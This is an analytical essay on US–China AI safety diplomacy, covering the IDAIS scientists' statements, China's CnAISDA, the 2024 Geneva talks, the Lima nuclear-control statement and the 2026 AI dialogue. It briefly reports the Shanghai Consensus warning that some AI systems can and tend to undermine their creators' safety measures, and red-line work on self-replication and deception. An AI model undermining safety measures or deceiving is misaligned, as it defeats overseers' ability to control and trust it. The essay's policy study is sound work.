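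The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, produced the "Shanghai Consensus", which warns that some existing AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. The scientists' earlier statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future risk. The Consensus calls for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation whose chief executive signed the text, names other signatories in its *Special Edition* (2025). They include Fu, Yao, Xue and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and, from the American side, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI.

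The group held its fifth meeting in April 2026 at the Royal Society in London. It is the latest meeting listed in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), published that June. The London statement focuses on people who misuse AI. It predicts that within a year criminals and other non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had, and that biological misuse will follow. Preventing such misuse is the kind of mutual interest that Edelman thought a dialogue could be based on.

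The demands are also more practical than before. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full statement in English and Chinese. Governments and developers would set, in a legal compact, the levels of hacking ability at which a model must undergo testing and its developer must delay release. Trusted defenders would get the most capable models first, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Countries would share signs of AI-enabled attacks and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The statement calls for the United States and China in particular to coordinate. It reports that AI systems can already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, but it does not return to the five red lines of 2024.

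### How a closed meeting writes a public text

The scientists talk in private and publish only the result. In Venice, they spent the first half of the event developing a statement, then presented it to policy experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). In Beijing, their first day of discussions produced a statement, which they took to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, also from FAR.AI, reports that the officials were enthusiastic and names Kai-Fu Lee of the developer 01.AI as one of the company heads.

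Under this arrangement, officials can welcome a text they had no part in negotiating, and their government can still disown it. Their enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of support, since officials risk little by praising a statement that creates no obligations until it becomes law.

A public text can reach far more people than a confidential memo. Guest and colleagues had considered early on whether to make such texts public. Fynn Heide, one of the three, went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum, and they published their advice to organisers on the same day as the first IDAIS statement. When names are attached, a reader in Washington can see which Chinese scientists share American worries. Participants can also use the text at home. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* presents the Shanghai Consensus as a global first and reports Yao's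 argument that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance, an idea that city officials have an obvious reason to like.

The disadvantage is that the text, like the published agreement on the digital economy, contains only what everybody could sign. Fu Ying and Bengio both signed the Beijing and Venice statements, but in Paris in February 2025 Fu publicly challenged Bengio's warnings about open-source AI. She argued that open models may be easier to misuse, but that outsiders can find their problems more easily. The Venice statement does not mention open-source models, so someone who read only the statement would not know that two of its best-known signatories disagreed about them. Open-source AI is one of the main policy questions, and it matters especially for China because many Chinese developers release their models openly.

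Translation causes smaller problems. The English version of the London statement ends by warning that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese footnote also defines "non-state actors" as people acting without a government's authorisation, while the English one lists individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. A hacking gang that works for a government might fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. These discrepancies don't matter much in a scientists' appeal, but they would in a treaty.

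### From the statements to a Chinese institute

After the Venice meeting, Zhang, one of the founders of IDAIS, claimed that many governments, including China's, had used its statements as a reference for their policies and regulations, but he didn't name a regulation. What the Chinese participants did at home is better evidence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces their work there through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

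A group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Britain and the United States had announced government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and several Chinese scholars wanted a counterpart. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist and IDAIS signatory Max Tegmark raised the subject on a panel, and Chinese panellists responded warmly. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become the national institute, and the eventual solution was a network that included many of them.

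Three IDAIS signatories were central to this. Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch. Fu Ying presented the body to foreigners as China's equivalent of the other safety institutes, in Paris and in a newspaper article. Yao has scientific prestige and a public letter of praise from Xi, Xue has long advised ministries, and Fu knows diplomacy.

CnAISDA's launch document borrows closely from the IDAIS statements. The Venice text calls for further scientific consensus on "risks and red lines", followed by early-warning thresholds, and the launch document calls for both in the same order. It also calls for the ability to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models", which resembles a phrase in the Beijing statement. However, the Chinese version is a weaker commitment because it calls only for early warnings about dangerous systems, without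 the thresholds.

The match is good evidence that the wording moved from the dialogue to the institute, but it doesn't show that IDAIS gave these people their ideas. Fu had led the drafting of principles on safe and controllable AI in 2019, and Xue had chaired the committee behind a 2021 government document stating that AI should always remain under human control. Some phrases may have moved in both directions. The 2023 Oxford statement called AI safety a global public good. Xue was the lead drafter of a Chinese report on that idea in July 2024, and two months later it was the headline of the Venice statement.

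Singer and colleagues are not complete outsiders either. Guest had co-written the advice to organisers with Heide, and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the study, signed the Venice statement. Still, they are cautious about what CnAISDA can do. When they wrote in June 2025, it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than a hundred full-time staff and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Some of its member institutions tested AI models, but it did not seem to do so itself. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it mostly to have a seat in international discussions.

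They also could not establish which part of the government backed CnAISDA, but thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. In July 2025 an official who runs one of the commission's centres said publicly that several institutions had set up CnAISDA with government support, which Concordia AI called the first such confirmation by an official. This makes the commission a more likely backer, but government support is not a mandate, and the official did not give the association any power over AI companies.

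Singer and colleagues had named that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of the association's influence at home, and the results were mixed. CnAISDA ran the first plenary session on safety in the conference's history and used it to release an updated set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. Five more companies joined the original seventeen, which included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The new version includes a commitment to take part in international safety dialogues, but it drops an earlier mention of AI agents and doesn't define the "frontier" risks that companies are supposed to prevent. Concordia AI found the companies' published safety practices rather generic. The conference also issued a global action plan with proposals for joint safety testing, but the plan didn't name a government body to carry them out.

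The dialogue may have had other effects. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had two researchers among the Venice signatories, published a risk framework with red lines and early warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication and deception. The laboratory used it to test eighteen advanced models, the most practical use of the idea so far. However, the laboratory's director had already proposed warning lines and red lines in 2024, before the Venice meeting.

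Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI at the 2026 World AI Conference. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists published by Stanford, identifies this as his first known reference to that risk, but cautions that he may not mean the same thing by it as IDAIS scientists do. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgment and power as machines take over more work. China's leaders may have taken up the subject partly because of the scientists, without accepting the scientists' view of the problem.

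There is less to test on the American side, because the organisers describe meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai but no equivalent meeting with serving American officials. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA appeared, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The dialogue had access to Chinese institutions while Washington was moving away from AI safety.

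### Whether the signatories only represent themselves

One objection to these statements is that the people who sign them agreed before they met. People who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI are unlikely to attend a three-day meeting in Venice to write about it, and organisers have little reason to invite them. Eleven of the nineteen people who signed at Oxford signed again in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

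The overlap extends beyond IDAIS. In September 2025, Nobel laureates and AI developers called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that many of them, including senior Chinese scientists, had signed a red-lines statement the year before. Because some people sign more than one declaration, a series of declarations can make support seem to be growing more than it is.

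The statements can't show what most Chinese AI researchers believe, and Singer and colleagues describe the people behind CnAISDA as a minority in Chinese AI policy. But a dialogue between rivals can be useful without measuring scientific opinion. Americans who doubt that China would ever cooperate on AI safety often assume that nobody important there takes the danger seriously. The involvement of a former vice foreign minister, a cabinet adviser and China's only Turing Award winner disproves that, however the organisers chose them.

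People who fear the same catastrophe can still disagree about how to prevent it, as Fu and Bengio did over government registration of models or limits on open-source releases. Texts that name specific measures are therefore more informative than those that only warn of the danger.

Similar views from people outside the circle would be more persuasive, and there is some evidence of them in China. Zheng Nanning, a senior scientist who briefed the party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, has not signed any of the first four statements. In July 2025 he warned that once AI systems control their own training, they could develop beyond what humans can predict or control. Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly about such risks before. He is only one scientist, but he had access to the top leadership and no obvious stake in the dialogue's success.

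### Company staff in Geneva

The scientists could ask developers to test their models, but most of them had no power to make it happen. Company staff are closer to those decisions. In July and October 2023, before the first IDAIS statement came out, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva. (Cohere is Canadian, although many reports call all three companies American.)

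The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and later accounts rely on its anonymous sources. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* identifies the convener as the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. DailyAI reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part.

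Only the Western side sent companies to these meetings, so they were not really talks between companies. Chinese academics could explain their country's views on AI safety, but they could not promise that ByteDance would change a test. Five months after the second meeting, the head of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, but nobody from a leading American developer did. The Venice statement was the first IDAIS statement signed by staff of major developers from both countries.

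The governments knew about the Geneva talks. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reported that they had been informed, and the newsletter Ben's Bites' *Secret talks among US companies and Chinese experts on AI safety* identified those informed as the White House and British and Chinese officials. Officials could therefore have asked participants afterwards what the other side had said, though this did not make the talks a backchannel.

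The participants discussed the misuse of AI, including misinformation, and looked for common ground on safety standards. They have published no known agreement, so the Geneva talks are harder to assess than any IDAIS meeting because there is no text to compare with what the companies did next. But the companies might not have attended without confidentiality. They had trade secrets to protect, and in 2023 American developers had good reason to worry about how meeting with Chinese state institutions would look at home.

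Company staff have kept meeting Chinese experts since then, usually at events that others organise. In December 2023, representatives of Anthropic and xAI joined an AI safety forum that Concordia AI chaired at a conference run by Tsinghua and a Hong Kong university. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Bowman of Anthropic among those who signed the Shanghai Consensus in 2025, along with StepFun's Zhu and two staff members of the state-affiliated institute that runs the Chinese companies' safety commitments. During the Shanghai conference that followed, industry participants from several regions also attended a closed workshop on how to give early warning of an AI crisis and coordinate the response.

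By 2026 an industry body was also involved in this work. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, now leads the Frontier Model Forum, which several large American developers founded to work on safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists him on the steering committee of a scientific exchange held that May, alongside scientists from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

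These contacts let staff from rival developers compare research and get to know one another. They fall well short of an arrangement for American and Chinese developers to warn each other about dangerous flaws or serious accidents. To set one up, each company would have to decide what it could reveal to a competitor, and lawyers and security officials in both countries would want a say.

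## The official talks in Geneva in 2024 and the nuclear statement

The first official US–China talks on AI grew out of confidential meetings between Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up this "strategic channel" in Bali in November 2022. The plan stalled three months later, when the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had flown across North America. *The inside story of the secret backchannel between the US and China* (Sevastopulo, 2024), published in the Financial Times, reconstructs what happened next from interviews with officials on both sides.

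Sullivan and Wang first met in Vienna in May 2023, where they talked for more than eight hours over two days. Only four officials from each side came to dinner, so that the two men could talk without reciting talking points. A Chinese official said that Wang pressed the same three points in Vienna and at the next two meetings, in Malta and Bangkok: Taiwan was a red line, China did not accept that the relationship was a "competition", and it opposed American export controls. Those controls, which date from October 2022, restrict American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China, and they later became the main dispute in Geneva.

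Sullivan and Wang met in Malta in September 2023 to plan a summit between the two presidents. They discussed creating an AI dialogue, reopening military communications and making a deal on the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

The strategic channel was a backchannel in the sense that the presidents had authorised it and the two men met privately. But Delaney reported in *Top US and China envoys meet in Vienna* that the White House and Chinese state media announced the Vienna meeting as soon as it ended. The two governments therefore already had a working official channel when they decided to hold official talks on AI. By then, experts from both countries had been discussing AI for four years. Sevastopulo does not mention these discussions, though officials describing their own diplomacy might have left them out.

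### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports Sullivan's later recollection that Xi and Wang had both seemed convinced in private that the two countries had to cooperate in some form, but that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. The article also reports that the Chinese leaders wanted an emergency line for AI, so the idea of an incident channel is at least as old as the Woodside summit.

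The two governments took six months to hold the first session. Magnier reports in *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues* that Sullivan and Wang made progress in Bangkok in January 2024 towards starting the dialogue in the spring. One US official told Sevastopulo that Wang's priorities there were Taiwan and the overlap between economics, technology and security.

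American officials tried to keep expectations low. One told reporters that the talks would cover risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and lay the groundwork for later rounds, but would not seek any major deal (Radio Free Asia, *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*). Another told the South China Morning Post (2024) that American technology controls were "not up for negotiation". Explaining why the talks were useful, a colleague told the newspaper that other countries would take the American approach to AI safety more seriously if they saw the United States engaging with China.

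Washington may also have wanted China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported on the eve of the session that the United States was urging Beijing to do so.

### Two delegations with different jobs

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on the National Security Council (NSC), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' translation, *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, also lists Chinese officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's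 foreign affairs office. Neither government listed officials from its defence ministry.

Two American technology specialists met with a Chinese diplomat responsible for relations with the United States. The Chinese agencies that write AI rules also attended, but in a supporting role. In Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, the China scholar Karman Lucero argues that this reflected what each government wanted. The Americans treated the dialogue as a place to discuss particular dangers, such as AI-powered biological weapons, separately from other disputes, while the Chinese treated it primarily as a meeting about US–China relations. Lucero adds that Communist Party leaders consider international talks on AI too important to leave to technical experts or company heads.

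Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* makes a similar point by comparing the AI talks with earlier climate talks, which Beijing had valued partly as cooperation that steadied the whole relationship. If Beijing saw the AI dialogue the same way, it would have had little reason to hold a session that left out China's largest grievance about AI.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation had arrived with high hopes. They said the Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. The newspaper does not give the four attendees' nationalities, but their account reflects American disappointment, and no Chinese participant has given an equally frank one.

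The choice of delegations probably made this mismatch worse, but it did not create the dispute. Wang had complained about export controls throughout the strategic channel, so a Chinese delegation led by AI regulators would very likely have raised them too. According to Lucero, many Chinese specialists saw the risks the Americans described as distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Some suspected that Washington was using safety to keep China in second place. Sullivan said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

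Former American officials also disagree about how sincere the Chinese dismissals were. Sullivan believes that Chinese leaders really found loss of control abstract, because they expected AI to spread through factories and services rather than leap suddenly to AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the session, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI, or as unaware of its dangers, as it claimed. Sullivan was not at the session but had spoken with Wang at length elsewhere, so the two men may have been judging from different conversations. By then, the experts' dialogue had shown that some well-connected Chinese specialists took these dangers seriously, but the Foreign Ministry was not obliged to discuss them on American terms.

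### Two summaries of one meeting

The governments did not issue a joint statement. Each published its own summary, or readout: the Americans in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and the Chinese in a text that appeared in English as CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). (CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster.)

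| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Topics | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe and fair" |
| Global rules | A global consensus, with no institution named | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as "the main channel" |
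| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The rows on topics and complaints fit what the attendees described. The American text covers safety and risk and does not mention export controls. The Chinese text adds global governance and is broad enough to include any other issue that concerned either side. The American complaint about misuse is vague, and Geopolitechs guesses that it referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

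The difference over global rules is also substantive. China has more support in the United Nations, where developing countries form a majority, than in the smaller groups of allies that Washington often works through. A promise to build "consensus" could therefore mean very different things to the two delegations.

Both readouts are polite, and neither announces a second session or mentions nuclear weapons. The subject may still have come up, because readouts contain only what a government wants to publish. But someone reading only these two texts would not have predicted that the presidents would agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons six months later.

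### The agreement in Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters that the official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

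In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) insists that the sentence was hard to agree on and writes that the two sides negotiated for more than a year. Few people would argue for letting a machine start a nuclear war, but he says that general Chinese scepticism about American proposals was an obstacle, and so was Russia. Moscow had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would visibly part from its partner by agreeing to the idea with Washington.

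Other evidence suggests that Beijing hesitated until late in the negotiation. At a briefing after the Lima meeting, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a Seoul conference text that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing had changed its mind and, if so, why. Sullivan said he could not speak for the Chinese. When pressed, he said only that the two countries did not have this agreement at Woodside and had it now, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

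China may have disliked something else in the Seoul text, or it may have preferred to make the commitment directly to Washington. Xi may also have wanted to end his dealings with Biden cooperatively, shortly before an unpredictable successor took office. It is unclear from the public record which of these mattered most.

### Whether Geneva was a failure

Ryan Hass has given the harshest verdict on the Geneva session, calling it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in a conversation he recorded with Edelman in Geneva two years later. He thought the two governments had not done the groundwork, so they arrived with different ideas about the agenda and what they would achieve.

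Hass was at Brookings in 2024 and did not explain how he knew this, but the four attendees' account supports him. So does an essay in *AI* by Sun and Zhang (2024) of Tsinghua CISS, published two days after the Lima meeting. They complained that politics had drawn attention away from the technology, that the discussion tended to stall on American restrictions, and that the two sides expected different results. They recommended that before the next round the governments hold preliminary meetings, or authorise Track 2 groups to clarify aims. Hass and Sun are on opposite sides of the same expert dialogue, so they may have discussed the talks with each other, and experts have some interest in finding that officials need their help. The attendees' account to the Los Angeles Times is better evidence because they were describing what they saw.

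China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) offers slight evidence to the contrary. It reports that Chinese and American representatives prepared for months before the presidents' commitment in November 2023, but it does not show that anyone had settled an agenda for the talks the following May.

Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, is more positive about the talks. It says in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the May 2024 dialogue "produced an agreement later that year" on human control of nuclear weapons, but does not explain how. The White House made a weaker version of the claim in its Lima readout, which refers to "building on a candid and constructive dialogue on AI" just before the sentence on nuclear weapons. This gives the claim some support, although governments like to present agreements as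 results of their earlier meetings.

Sullivan's timeline counts against the stronger claim. If the negotiation took more than a year, it began no later than the Woodside summit, about six months before Geneva, so the Geneva session cannot have started it. The session did not settle the matter either, since China turned down the Seoul text afterwards. Neither delegation listed anyone from a defence ministry. A week after the session, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, still suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future talks.

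The Geneva talks may still have helped bring about the nuclear statement. If American officials were pressing China to join a nuclear declaration that week, as Table.Media reported, they had a chance to explain in person what they wanted. Sullivan concedes that the session produced no significant results, but he says it identified areas of risk that needed more work, which he does not name. He and Wang may well have handled the rest of the negotiation through their own channel, which they had used to prepare the previous summit and which took Sullivan to Beijing in August 2024, but no published account confirms this.

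Hass was assessing how well the governments had prepared for Geneva, while Concordia AI, in its newsletter, was assessing what came afterwards. The evidence for poor preparation is strong, but the evidence that the session caused the nuclear statement is mostly that it came first. Geneva was probably a weak step in a negotiation that had begun earlier and succeeded partly for other reasons.

### Whether the experts prepared the way

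Colin Kahl and Jack Shanahan, two Americans from the expert talks, connect those talks with the nuclear statement. Kahl's time at the Pentagon gives his view some weight, but he left in 2023, before most of the negotiation.

The best document in their favour is an article that Brookings published in the weeks before Geneva. It reports that the American and Chinese teams had already reached a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. The teams reached this understanding at least six months before the two presidents agreed on nearly the same thing. The Chinese version of the presidents' statement is even closer to the experts' wording. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) reports that the leaders stressed human control, "instead of AI", over the decision.

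This shows that the experts agreed first, but not that the governments got the idea from them. There are few ways to write that a person should decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, so similar wording is much weaker evidence here than it was for the longer and more unusual phrases that CnAISDA shared with the IDAIS statements. The idea was also circulating independently among officials. Sullivan recalls Russia opposing such language in international bodies, so someone must have proposed it there.

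The negotiators lacked Chinese consent. The experts could have helped here in a different way, by reassuring each government about the other. Tsinghua CISS sent summary reports to Chinese government departments, so officials in Beijing could have read that American specialists, including former senior officials, wanted the principle for its own sake. The American experts could have told former colleagues in Washington that informed people in China would accept it. Either message would have helped with the suspicion that Sullivan describes, but neither would have done anything about Russia.

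Sullivan does not credit the experts. In his 2026 essay, he discusses the nuclear statement and calls Track 2 talks valuable, but he does not connect the two. He was better placed than any of the experts to know what influenced the negotiation, at least on the American side. But national security advisers do not always know where their staff's ideas come from, and former officials tend to remember their own diplomacy best.

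To settle the question, a historian would need the Chinese Foreign Ministry's files, or at least an official in Beijing willing to explain the decision. A memo citing the experts' agreement would be strong evidence of influence, while the absence of any mention of them in a file would be fairly strong evidence against it. Neither government has released such records. For now, the experts plausibly made the statement easier to reach, but there is no good evidence that it depended on them.

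### What the statement requires

The nuclear statement is a political declaration that two leaders made at a meeting, not a treaty. The governments published it in separate summaries and did not sign a common text, though Sullivan calls it a joint statement. The leaders "affirmed the need" for human control, which is weaker than promising to maintain it. But each government put the principle on record at the highest level, so openly abandoning it would do either one some diplomatic harm.

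The statement does not define control. Suppose an AI system monitoring satellites and radar reports that missiles are on their way and recommends a counterattack. The president has six minutes to decide and orders the strike because the screen shows 98 per cent confidence. This would seem to satisfy the text because a human made the decision, even though the president relied almost entirely on the system's analysis. A stricter definition might require that the president have independent information, or that officers be able to question the system's conclusion.

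The nuclear statement covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. Its literal wording does not cover early-warning systems, the communications that carry an order, the software that selects targets, or conventional weapons that might threaten the other side's nuclear forces. The American and Chinese versions also differ slightly. Xinhua's version explicitly excludes AI from the decision, while the American sentence affirms human control without mentioning AI, though it appears in a passage on AI risks.

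Neither side accepted inspections, information exchange or a procedure for raising suspected violations. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but not algorithms. The secrecy problem that Kahl raised for military AI would be worst here, because checking whether a human controlled a launch would mean looking inside the nuclear command system.

Sullivan never claimed that the statement had removed an urgent danger, and said at the Lima briefing that he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He saw the long-term risk as two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in these fields. He later described the statement as "a breaking of the seal". It achieved very little as arms control, because it probably did not require either country to change its plans. Its value was as a precedent,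 and would depend on whether the governments built on it.

Sun Chenghao has suggested that the United States and China could bring other nuclear powers, such as Russia, Britain and France, into the agreement and work out detailed procedures for assessing risk and keeping humans in control. Extending the agreement to Russia would test the obstacle Sullivan describes. To write detailed procedures, both sides would have to explain what they mean by control.

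### The lapse

Biden had two months left in office when he met Xi in Lima. A reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, and he answered, "No, obviously not." During the transition, Sullivan urged Trump's team to take up the dialogue, but he told the Los Angeles Times that they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem very interested.

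The Geneva talks left little in place that could outlast a change of president. According to Geopolitechs, the two governments had agreed to hold a second round, but it did not take place. The talks had no permanent office or regular schedule, and the strategic channel that had created them depended on Sullivan, who left government in January 2025. Under Trump, official dealings over AI focused on chip controls and access to computing power, which the Americans had tried to keep out of the Geneva talks.

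The experts kept meeting throughout this period, but Sullivan argued in January 2026 that there was "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement", even if it began modestly. His own record gives that claim some support, since only Biden and Xi could make the nuclear statement. But the governments then held no formal session on AI for two years after Geneva, which shows how easily official talks can lapse. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, but Trump and Xi agreed to resume them that same week.

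## The official AI dialogue agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it gave no agenda, date or list of participants. The US government issued no matching statement, as the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out that summer.

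US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the trip's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and could begin within four to eight weeks. AI Safety in China reported both remarks but cautioned that Beijing had not confirmed the timetable.

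Bessent's window ran from 12 June to 10 July, counting from the end of the visit, and no session seems to have taken place in that time. Reuters reported on 21 July that the governments still planned to hold the dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Three days later, Chinese spokesman Lin Jian said only that China was willing to carry out what the two leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026).

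Rivalry among American agencies may help explain the delay. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government up to thirty days' access to their most capable models before release, so that security agencies can test the models' hacking abilities. The Asia Society describes several agencies competing to lead this work. Bessent may have named a date before officials in Washington had decided who would attend.

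The two sides also described the purpose differently. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said before the May summit that the countries should "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off", which suggests a wider agenda than keeping AI models from terrorists. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. They expected more American restrictions whatever the talks produced.

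### Bessent's preparations

The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Trump had put Bessent in charge of those, so Bessent dealt with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States. Diplomats and White House technology staff had run the Geneva talks in 2024. When Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He in New York on 20 September, AI was on the agenda. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. Bessent said the same day that the two sides were discussing how to set it up, according to WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

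American and Chinese experts had complained that the governments went to Geneva without enough preparation. This time a cabinet member worked on one specific proposal with his counterpart before the presidents met, and the presidents approved it within the week.

Neither government seemed to want much more than that. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. A Chinese government spokesperson had already rejected a proposal from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the most advanced AI work, calling it unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors.

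Xi sounded more cautious than Trump about AI, but he did not propose a rule. At the White House that day he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", the news agency AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### The September texts compared

The White House published its account of the agreement, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI.

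| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
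| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed to use "SI" | No such agreement listed |

Apart from the name, the two passages are almost identical, so officials very likely negotiated them together. After Geneva, by contrast, each government wrote its own summary, and the two barely overlapped. One small difference is that a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text, while the Chinese text requires one in November. The White House also treats the dialogue as already existing, but both governments say they still have to set up the incident channel.

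Both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. That could be the AI discussion in New York on 20 September, or even the Geneva session. But *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak that cites the US administration, describes the November talks as inaugural.

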